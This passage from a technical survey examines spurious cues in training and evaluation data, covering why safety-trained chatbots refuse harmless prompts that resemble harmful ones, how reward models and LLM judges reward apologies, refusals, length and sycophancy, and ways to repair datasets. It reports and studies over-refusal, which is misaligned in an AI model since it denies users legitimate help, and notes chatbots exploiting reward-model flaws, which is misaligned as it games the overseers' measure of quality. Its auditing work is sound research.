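where x′ is another prompt. K measures how far the parameter changes that affect the model's output for x also affect its output for x′. If K is high for a harmless prompt, learning to refuse x makes the model more likely to refuse that prompt too.

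Lu and colleagues estimated K, the similarity between prompts, for 25 harmful and 25 harmful-looking but harmless prompts from XSTest, along with 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between the harmful and harmful-looking prompts and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. They therefore trace the similarity to pretraining, before the model learns to refuse. But XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts use similar vocabulary, so prompts from other sources might have shown less similarity.

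Their best evidence comes from an experiment that added a training stage before safety training. In this stage, models learned to give harmful and merely harmful-looking prompts more distinct activations, which lowered K. After the same safety training as before, Qwen2.5 7B answered 71% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 34% without the extra stage. Adding the same harmful-looking prompts to ordinary training raised the score only to 53%, so the extra data alone do not explain the gain. The share of harmful prompts that received a safe response barely changed, from 95% to 94%. The researchers measured compliance by searching for refusal phrases, a method with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

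Chen and colleagues ask why models still refuse such prompts when the training data include correct, helpful answers to them. For each prompt, they define a preference for refusal:

m = log p(refusal | prompt) − log p(helpful answer | prompt)

A gradient is the direction in which training changes a model's parameters for a given example. In Llama 2, the gradients of harmful examples were similar to one another, so their effects added up. They were also more similar to the gradients for refusing harmless prompts that look harmful than to the gradients for answering those prompts. Each training step on harmful examples therefore tends to raise m for these harmless prompts and counteract the correct examples.

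Part of this similarity may come from the responses, because refusals tend to use the same few phrases. Pairing plainly harmless prompts with refusals and measuring their gradients would show how much of the similarity depends on the prompts. Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's activations in two dimensions. Harmful and harmful-looking prompts formed separate groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. But a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information, so the groups may still be distinguishable in the full activations.

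The explanations are compatible. Xue and colleagues identify text in the training data that can become tied to refusal, while Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues describe how refusals could spread to similar prompts. All three suggest that harmless prompts are most likely to be wrongly refused when they resemble the harmful training examples, so the harmful examples are a good source of test material. But the evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and none of the studies fully separates the effect of wording from the effect of subject.

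### A test set that crosses harm with the cue

An auditor can separate them by writing prompts in groups of four, so that harmless and harmful requests appear both with and without the cue. In these invented examples, the cue is the command form:

| | Question | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | How do I write a letter of complaint to my landlord? | Write a letter of complaint to my landlord. |
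| Harmful | How do I write a threatening letter to my landlord? | Write a threatening letter to my landlord. |

To build and use such a set:

1. Choose one cue from a word count or from the harmless wording in harmful training examples.
2. Write at least 100 groups on varied subjects, keeping the four prompts in each group similar in length.
3. Have two people label each prompt as harmless or harmful without knowing which cue is under test, and discard groups where they disagree.
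4. For cues that are single words, add a version with an unrelated word in the same position, to measure the effect of any edit.
5. Keep the whole set out of training, and record refusals, partial answers and full answers separately.

The auditor then compares refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses 4% of the harmless questions, 30% of the harmless commands, 80% of the harmful questions and 96% of the harmful commands. Phrasing a prompt as a command raises the refusal rate by 26 percentage points for harmless prompts and by 16 points for harmful ones.

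To measure how well the model recognises harm, the auditor can use a statistic called J:

J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

In the example, J is 0.76 for questions and 0.66 for commands. A test set with only harmless questions and harmful commands, the pattern in WildGuard's training data, would give a J of 0.92 and hide the problem. *RefusalBench* uses the same statistic to compare refusals of harmless biology prompts with refusals of dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Refusing a dual-use prompt is not always right, so an auditor using them should decide beforehand which ones the model ought to answer.

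Because the prompts come in pairs, the significance test should use only the pairs in which the model's decision changes. For example, a model might refuse only the command in 13 of 100 harmless pairs and only the question in 3. If the form had no effect, those 16 pairs should split about evenly. An exact test gives the observed split a p-value of about 0.02. If many pairs share a sentence frame, the auditor should resample whole frames instead.

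## Checking preference data, reward models and LLM judges

Much of a chatbot's behaviour, including when it refuses, comes from training on preference data, which consists of pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A reward model learns from these pairs to score responses, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. An LLM judge is a language model that also evaluates responses, but it is prompted to grade or compare them rather than trained on the pairs. In all three, a phrase that usually accompanies good responses can become a proxy for quality.

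### How training amplifies a phrase

Developers usually train a reward model to minimise this loss on each pair:

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

Here s is a response's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. A reward model can therefore lower the loss by giving higher scores for any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not that feature makes a response better.

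Take an invented example. In each of 100 pairs, one response opens with "I'm sorry", and in 80 of them that response is the chosen one, because most of these prompts deserved a refusal. Suppose that the reward model cannot yet recognise those prompts, so the scores in a pair differ only by an amount w that the model adds for the phrase. The average loss is then

−0.8 log σ(w) − 0.2 log σ(−w)

The loss is 0.69 when w is 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.50 when σ(w) = 0.8, at w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The reward model now adds 1.39 points to any response that opens with "I'm sorry", including needless refusals.

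The chatbot's training then raises its average score, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the usual penalty, the best the chatbot can do is to multiply the odds of the phrase by e^(w/β), provided that responses with and without it otherwise score the same. For a chatbot that used to open 10% of its responses with "I'm sorry", the result depends heavily on β:

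| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds of the phrase multiplied by | Responses that open with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 97% |

With a weak penalty, the chatbot apologises more often than the chosen responses in the data. Real reward models also learn from other features of the text, which would normally make w smaller. Training the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model, does not avoid the problem, because these methods learn equivalent preferences from the pairs (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*).

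It is much easier to study such flaws in a reward model than to study whether chatbots exploit them. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the claim that chatbots do exploit them, but its own experiments measure only the scores.

### Counting phrases in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the counting stages of *UNMASK* on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. They did not test any reward model on the patterns they found, so the results describe only the data. These are some of the patterns:

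| Subset | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, refusal phrase in the response | Chosen | 161 | 1.00 |
| Safety | Apologetic word such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Safety | "cannot", "can't" or "unable" | Chosen | 10.2 | 0.67 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Maths | "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 0.50 |
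| Factuality | Section headers in Markdown | Chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 0.81 |

The precision figures should be compared with the base rates. The published statistics imply that only about a quarter of the responses were chosen and roughly three quarters were rejected. The precision of 0.50 for "step by step" as a predictor of chosen responses is therefore twice the base rate, while the 0.82 for long responses as a predictor of rejection is only a little above it. The odds ratio for length is high because only about 42% of short responses were rejected.

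The odds ratio of 161 is less exact than it looks. A precision of 1.00 means that no rejected response matched the pattern, so the odds ratio presumably depends on the usual correction for a zero count. If so, doubling the size of the dataset with the same proportions would roughly double it. Ravuru and Srivastava also attribute it to "apologetic refusals", although in their list the pattern requires a prompt about personal information, and apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5.

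They describe the results for length and formatting as recovering known biases of reward models. Those biases favour long responses and lists, but in Focus and another subset, Ties, longer responses tend to be rejected. A reward model with the usual bias would lose points on these subsets, and one that simply preferred short responses would gain some. This is a flaw in a test, but it would be more harmful if the test rewarded the usual bias.

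The maths opener is the clearest artefact in the table. Announcing a step-by-step solution doesn't make the solution correct, and the longer phrase is so specific that it may come from a single model that wrote many of the chosen responses. By contrast, the Harry Potter house names that went with chosen responses in Ties are probably just the correct answers to a question about them. In a subset called Precise IF, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this could mean either that the subset has no surface cues or that their code could not express them.

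### When the refusal is the right answer

The pattern with the highest odds ratio is probably not an artefact. If a prompt asks for someone's private details, a safety benchmark should reward refusing, and replacing the refusal with the details would change which response should be preferred. The pattern also depends on the prompt, so it cannot predict the preferred response from wording alone.

"I can't share her address" refuses just as clearly as "I'm sorry, but I can't share her address", so by Eisenstein's standard the label should not depend on whether the response apologises. But counting apologetic words cannot separate apologies from refusals, because most apologies in such data appear in refusals.

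An auditor can separate the effect of apologising from the effect of refusing by comparing apologetic and unapologetic refusals of harmful requests. If the apologetic ones are still more likely to be chosen, the apology itself is a cue. If the difference disappears, the original count reflected refusals rather than apologies.

Refusal itself becomes a cue when the data contain too few harmless prompts. If refusals win nearly every comparison, a reward model can learn to favour them without using the prompt, and a chatbot trained on its scores may refuse harmless requests. In RewardBench 2's safety subset, about a third of the responses containing "cannot", "can't" or "unable" were rejected, so refusals do not always win there. An auditor would have to split that count by whether the prompt was harmful to tell whether the rejected responses were needless refusals.

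### Testing an audit with a planted cue

An audit that finds no artefacts may have missed them. One way to check is to plant a cue in the data and see whether the audit finds it, as Singh planted capital letters to test a method on models. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue in a collection of 2.8 million texts that people had judged in everyday life, including jokes with their upvotes, academic papers with the decisions on them, and code that a project accepted or rejected.

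Spangher and colleagues trained models to predict these outcomes and wanted to exclude features that predict an outcome without reflecting the quality of the work. They used three checks:

- Channel tests look for signals that do not depend on the content, such as the time of posting. One of these tests scrambles the text and checks whether the model can still predict the outcome. Another inspects the most predictive word sequences.
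- Path tests ask whether a feature predicts the outcome only because it accompanies something else. Horror prompts, for instance, might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. Comparing stories within a genre would show whether the first person matters by itself.
- A language model then answers yes or no to whether each feature reflects the way an item was collected or selected, or its context, rather than its quality.

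To plant the cue, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others. They also resampled the jokes so that the period a joke came from predicted its success. They report that the audit detected these artefacts with 100% accuracy.

That is a useful minimum, but the footnote mark was an easy target. Its odds ratio is 6.9, more than twice that of negation in MultiNLI, and in a balanced set a one-line rule based on it would be right 70% of the time. It is also plainly unrelated to how good a joke is. An apology in safety data is harder to judge because it is correlated with something that does deserve a reward, and a language model asked whether it is spurious might reasonably answer either way. A more demanding test would plant several cues of decreasing strength, some of them correlated with quality, and report the weakest one the audit finds.

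On one task in the collection, predicting upvotes for short stories on Reddit, the main model had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Accounting for 70 spurious features lowered the AUC by 0.05, about a sixth of the model's advantage over chance. The proportion may be quite different in preference data for chatbots, because upvotes are many readers' judgements of finished work, not comparisons of two chatbot responses.

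### A benchmark that current models can partly solve without the prompt's author

Partial-input tests also work on preference data. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains one, although the paper does not present it that way. The benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that the user cared about. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response with instructions to cover those points and the rejected one with instructions to avoid them.

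In the main experiment, the reward models saw the question and the responses but not the user's profile, because most of them are not built to use one. A response that differed from its rival only in suiting the user should then have been impossible to identify, and accuracy should have been close to 50%. The scores of three recent commercial models were well above that:

| Model | Art and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
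|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |

Ma and colleagues present the top score as evidence that even the best models struggle with personal preferences. But a model without the profile has no information about the user, so its many correct answers need explaining. Their explanation is that what one user wants often overlaps with what most people want, and they state that separate analyses ruled out stylistic shortcuts.

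Their human ratings support the first part. On a five-point scale, annotators rated the chosen responses between 0.27 and 0.67 points higher for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The gap for personal fit was much larger, at about 3.4 points, but the smaller gaps still contradict the claim that the responses differ "exclusively" in personal fit. An instruction to avoid certain points can easily produce a slightly evasive answer, which a good judge would mark down without knowing who had asked.

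A high score without the user's profile is therefore not necessarily a sign of an artefact, for the same reason that Balepur and colleagues' models could answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. But that score, rather than 50%, is the baseline for measuring how much the profile helps.

### Five biases and what people prefer

Bharadwaj and colleagues edited responses to vary one feature at a time, to find out which cues reward models and judges use. They tested length, list formatting (which they call "structure"), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In their jargon example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

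They built each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.

The comparison is between the two rewritten versions because rewriting tends to leave its own traces. Comparing a rewrite with the original answer would mix any effect of those traces with the effect of the feature.

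The researchers used 100 questions for each feature and three human judgements of each pair. They calculated two rates for every preference model: skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. They tested four open reward models and three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

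On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models preferred the longer response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the response with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The judges chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly divided.

A high skew is not always a bias. In the paper, models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them about as often, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features. A model can also disagree with people on individual pairs even when their overall skews are similar. For sycophancy, the reward models' overall skew was close to that of people, but the models disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs.

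The human majority is an unreliable standard for some features. The published agreement rates count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the rate of 71.9% for length implies that all three annotators agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. Averaged over the five features, a single annotator differed from the majority on about 22% of pairs. It is fairer to compare the models' 39.4% with this 22% than with zero, though 22% is somewhat too low because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. For vagueness, three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about, annotated the pairs.

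The pairs also isolate individual features less well than the design suggests. In the published example for vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of short items with headings, so a model biased towards lists would prefer the vague answer whatever its content. The printed instruction for removing structure also duplicates the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the structure pairs would not isolate formatting.

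### From the data to the scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the Skywork preference collection, which all four reward models had trained on. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They conclude that models may turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

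Skew is a poor measure of amplification, although the jump from 65.5% to 89.5% for structure seems to fit. Skew counts how often a response wins and ignores the margin. In the invented example above, a reward model that added 0.01 points for "I'm sorry" would prefer the apologetic version of two otherwise identical responses every time, and so would one that added 10 points. A model that had learned exactly the imbalance in its training data, without amplifying it, could therefore have a skew of nearly 100% on well-matched pairs. To measure amplification, an auditor should report the average difference in scores and compare it with the difference from a real improvement in quality, such as correcting a factual error.

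Jargon shows no amplification, even when measured by skew. The training data favoured it slightly, but the models preferred it in slightly less than half of the test pairs. The models still differed from the annotators, who disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers.

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. To make these pairs, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the label. In the new pairs, jargon, for example, appears only in rejected responses. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

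| Feature | Skew before, compared with people | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Much higher | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | Much higher | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | Much higher | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly lower | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | About equal | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

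The average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals treat the scores before and after as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis might have been more decisive.

The results for structure and sycophancy follow from the design. Every new pair penalises the feature, so training lowers the skew even where the model's preference for the feature already matched people's or was weaker. In effect, the new data contain the opposite artefact. The method suits features that people dislike, so an auditor should collect human judgements for comparison before deciding whether to correct the model.

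### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Counterfactual pairs test features that somebody has thought of. Christian and colleagues instead searched for whatever a reward model scores high or low. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That was about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Li and Liu used the same brute-force idea to check a prompt-injection detector.

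The words at the top of each list are mostly what one would hope for, with "love" and "wonder" for one small Gemma model and "freedom" for a small Llama model from the same developer. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to words for violence, slurs and also "blacks". The Llama model gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was second from last. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of identity groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses, so the models learned to penalise the names. They consider this explanation likely but do not support it with counts from the training data. The pattern resembles the false alarms that toxicity classifiers raise over identity terms.

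Those two models are also among the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Both were trained on the Skywork collection, so the preference data alone cannot easily explain why their lists differ so much. Christian and colleagues found that the underlying language model helped predict how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens, even after they accounted for the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. A reward model may therefore rely on cues that no audit of its preference data would reveal.

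The scores depend on how the question is framed. The researchers replaced "greatest" with "best" and then with "worst", and used published word lists to measure how positive or negative each token was. With "best", scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones in nine of the ten models. With "worst", this pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually, so it is much less certain.

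The rankings for "best" and "worst" were not the reverse of each other. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, as one would expect of code fragments. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and the obscure word "sonder". "Depends" is noncommittal and "impossible" is close to a refusal, which suggests that a reward model can score caution highly almost regardless of the question. A simple test is to pair a stock response such as "It depends" with many unrelated questions and check whether its scores stay high.

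The models also tended to give common words higher scores. Christian and colleagues compare this effect to people's preference for familiar things and say it remained after they controlled for how positive the words were. With that control, however, the number of models with a significant effect fell from ten to two for "best" and from eight to five for "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for "worst".

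Single-token answers are very unlike the responses in normal preference data, so a low score for a word does not show that the word would lower the score of a full response. The list is most useful for choosing candidates for counterfactual edits. For example, if a group name ranks near the bottom, the next step is to score pairs of complete answers that differ only in which group they mention. The test cannot find cues that span several tokens, such as "step by step". Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to extend their search to longer sequences, because trying every combination would take too long.

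### An apology in front of a harmful answer

LLM judges are often used to decide which of two chatbots is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether stock phrases can influence these judgements. They had 11 models judge 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material.

They made an apologetic version of a response by putting a fixed sentence in front of it and changing nothing else. For example, they added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." to the start of a list of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. They tested four other changes in a similar way: a fake source, a closing offer of further help, wordier phrasing, and a swap in the order of the two responses.

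In one test, the judge compared a response with an apologetic version of the same response and could declare a tie. The net win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the apologetic version won minus the percentage it lost. In the other test, the judge compared responses from two chatbots, and the researchers measured how much one chatbot's win rate changed when they added the apology to all of its responses.

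| Judge | Net win rate of the apology over the same text | Shift in win rate between two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

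In the first test, GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic version safer when the texts were otherwise identical. This is the source of the paper's headline figure, that apologies can skew preferences "by up to 98%". Like skew, the figure shows that the phrase can decide between otherwise equal texts, but not how much weight it carries against a real difference. The second test is closer to how people use judges. The largest shift there was 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons between chatbots. The order of the responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

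Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat a tie as the only correct answer in the first test because both responses contain the same harmful content. It is hard to see how disowning that content in an opening sentence would help a reader of the tweets, though one could argue that it makes the response marginally safer. The added sentence contains both an apology and a refusal, so the test cannot show which of them the judges responded to. Adding only "I'm sorry" to some responses and only "I cannot respond to this" to others would separate the two effects.

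Agreement with people did not prevent the judges from being swayed. The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models usually agreed more than smaller ones, but they were not consistently harder to sway. If most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that relies only on apologies will agree with the annotators very often. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement may therefore pick one that relies on this cue.

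Wordiness barely affected these judges, changing win rates by at most two points. Length, however, was one of the features on which Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges differed most from people. Judges in one study assessed safety, while those in the other assessed which response was better, so a judge that is robust on one question may not be robust on another.

### How far juries helped

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries of several judges, which decide by majority vote. They compared a jury of the larger model from each family, a jury of the smaller ones, and a hand-picked jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They picked Command R Plus because it had resisted most of the artefacts, and the other two because they agreed well with people and had opposite biases about response order.

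The hand-picked jury was the most robust of the three and much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still influenced it. In the table, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favour apologies and can outvote Command R Plus, which may be why the apology remained a problem. A majority vote cancels opposing biases but not those that most members share. A shared bias towards apologies is especially likely because chatbots from different companies have often learned to refuse in similar words.

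The researchers chose this jury using results from the same tests they then evaluated it on, so its advantage is probably somewhat inflated. They also work for Cohere, the developer of Command R Plus, which makes an independent replication more valuable. As an alternative to juries, they suggest asking a judge narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but they did not test this.

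All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The test is easy to repeat with any judge, and the second version gives a rough correction for a real comparison. Suppose adding an apology to every response raises a chatbot's win rate by 15 points, and one chatbot apologises in 60% of its responses and its rival in 20%. If the effect is proportional to the share of responses with an apology, about 6 points of the first chatbot's lead could come from its extra apologies.

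## Repairing the data or the model

Once an audit has shown that a model relies on a cue, there are four places to intervene: while people are writing the examples, in the finished dataset, during training, and in the trained model.

| Where the repair acts | What the auditor must know | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | That part of the input gives away the label, though not necessarily which words do it | New examples and labels | A new count finds different cues |
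| Dataset | The exact words or pattern | Lost examples, or the work of writing and checking new ones | The cue predicts another label, or the edits bring cues of their own |
| Training | Which examples contain the cue, or at least which ones a first model gets wrong | Some accuracy on ordinary examples | One group improves while another gets worse |
| Trained model | A list of cue words, or where the model represents the cue | Real evidence removed along with the cue | Accuracy drops across the board |

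It is worth confirming that a model uses the cue before trying to repair it. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several repairs on their IMDB model, although removing words such as "superb" had had no measurable effect on it. Retraining its last layer on balanced data left accuracy on IMDB almost unchanged (92.1% before, 91.9% after) but lowered it on a set of tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%. Accuracy on SST-2 rose by about a point. These figures come from a single training run, so they show at most that an unnecessary repair can do harm.

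### Changing how people write

Collecting more data under the same instructions does not remove an artefact. Gardner and colleagues showed this with a model of a biased writer. The instructions have to change, or the writers need feedback. Gururangan and colleagues suggested trying different prompts and training for crowd workers to encourage a wider range of strategies. They also suggested running a simple classifier during collection to flag examples that seem to rely on an overused strategy.

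In NLI, the flagging system could be a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the examples collected so far. If it confidently predicts the label of a new hypothesis, the worker has to write another. This has an advantage over methods that start from a word list, because the auditor does not need to know which words predict the label.

However, the classifier only catches habits it can detect, and workers who have to avoid "nobody" may switch to another stock phrase, so the word counts need repeating on each new batch. Rejecting sentences also makes each example more expensive, and workers may write strange or ambiguous sentences to get past the filter. If this makes the labels less reliable, a lower hypothesis-only score doesn't mean the dataset has improved.

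### Deleting the offending examples

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 against repairing a finished dataset by deleting the examples that contain the cue. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and its absence from contradictions is a new artefact.

The counts in this table are invented. The dataset starts with 1,000 hypotheses for each label, and the middle columns show how many contain "no".

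| Version of the dataset | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Share of "no" hypotheses that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 50 | 50 | 75% |
| All contradictions with "no" deleted | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 250 contradictions with "no" deleted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 33% |
| 250 neutral and 250 entailed hypotheses with "no" added | 300 | 300 | 300 | 33% |

A classifier trained on the second version can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. On text like the original data, that rule would be wrong for three quarters of the hypotheses containing "no". The last two versions remove the link between the word and the label, but only if the auditor also drops 250 hypotheses without "no" from each of the neutral and entailment classes to keep the three labels equally common.

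Balancing by deletion takes little work but leaves only 150 examples with "no", which is not much to learn negation from. Balancing by addition keeps the 300 contradictions but requires someone to write 500 new hypotheses, which may have their own patterns.

Gururangan and colleagues also considered deleting all the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. They objected that such examples teach things a model needs to know, such as that a dog is an animal. They recommended balancing the cues across labels instead, because the examples are labelled correctly and the problem is how often each cue appears with each label.

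### How much balancing is enough

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot solve the problem either. Their example with "very good" and "not bad" showed that a dataset can be balanced for single words and still let a classifier memorise word pairs. They argue that balancing pairs, then groups of three, and so on eventually removes what the model is supposed to learn.

They illustrate this with the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, so the data are balanced for single features, yet the two inputs together determine it. Balancing pairs of features would remove that information too. In general, if n is the length of the longest text in a dataset, balancing every combination of up to n features leaves nothing to learn.

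The general result is correct, but it describes a dataset that nobody would build, where even the full text doesn't indicate the label. It shows that balancing can go too far, but not how much balancing is too much. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They leave open whether some intermediate amount would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

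Their other evidence is the history of adversarial filtering, in which developers delete the examples that a strong model answers easily. The first baseline models scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSWAG, two filtered tests of common sense. Later models reached 86% and 93%, and most such gains came within a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that larger models learn subtler correlations. Larger models may instead be better at the task, which would explain the scores equally well. Only tests like those described in earlier sections could distinguish these explanations.

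Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance is undesirable. A model trained on a dataset that mentioned gifts equally often with happiness and disappointment would learn not to assume that people usually enjoy gifts. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, where they think a model should make no default assumption.

This objection applies only to some cues. It is a good reason not to balance "gift" or "excellent", but it doesn't justify keeping the link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI.

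Schwartz and Stanovsky propose three alternatives:

- **Richer contexts.** Training data should include more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that a model learns when the usual meaning of a word does not apply.
- **Abstaining or asking.** A model should be able to say that it cannot tell. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which is ambiguous, and it answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence.
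- **Fewer training examples.** A large pretrained model that needs only a few dozen examples has less opportunity to absorb the annotators' habits, though it may already have learned other shortcuts in pretraining.

None of these requires a list of cues. The paper is an opinion piece, though, and tests none of them beyond that one sentence.

### Adding edited copies

Counterfactual augmentation is a more targeted way to balance a dataset. It adds edited copies of existing examples to the training data, using either counterfactual edits or label-changing ones like those in contrast sets, so that the cue predicts the label less reliably.

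Román Jaimes automated label-changing edits for SNLI in 2025:

1. Rank two-word sequences with a version of LMI that uses the logarithm of the count, so that very common phrases matter less. For contradiction, this put "nobody is" at the top, where standard LMI had "in the".
2. Sample training examples containing the 20 top-ranked sequences.
3. Have GPT-5 mini change a few words of the premise so that the pair gets a new label. The hypothesis, which contains the cue, stays the same.
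4. Keep the new pair only if two judges, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both approve it.
5. Fine-tune the model on the originals and their edited copies, mixed with an equal number of random SNLI examples. Draw a new random sample for each pass through the data.

In one example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" followed from a premise about two boys on a trampoline. GPT-5 mini changed the premise to put the trampoline inside, so the hypothesis contradicted it.

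The model was ELECTRA-Small. Its training set had 14,631 originals, the same number of edited copies, and 29,262 random examples. The test set had 468 other originals and their edited copies. Consistency is the share of these 468 pairs in which the model labelled both versions correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Accuracy on originals and copies | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
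| Then fine-tuned on originals and copies only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then fine-tuned on those plus random examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The drop from 89.4% to 84.1% is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while it learns from new data. Mixing in ordinary examples prevented most of the drop without reducing consistency. The study attributes this to changing the sample of ordinary examples, but it did not test a fixed sample, so mixing in ordinary examples may have been enough by itself.

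The gain in consistency is too large to be chance with 468 pairs. We can be less sure what the model learned, because the same pipeline produced the training and test copies. GPT-5 mini wrote both, for many of the same word sequences, and was also one of the judges. Some of the gain could come from the model getting used to GPT-5 mini's edits. A contrast set written by people, or HANS, would have been a better test.

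The procedure also introduces a new artefact. It turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no edited pair is neutral. A model could learn to rule out the neutral label when a premise is written in GPT-5 mini's style.

Cues for neutral are not really balanced either. In SNLI, "tall human" occurs almost exclusively in neutral hypotheses. Among the originals and copies together, half of the hypotheses containing it are neutral, which Román Jaimes's approach counts as neutralised. But only a sixth of all the originals and copies are neutral, so the phrase still makes the label three times as likely as the base rate, and its PMI has not changed. Producing some neutral copies would fix this.

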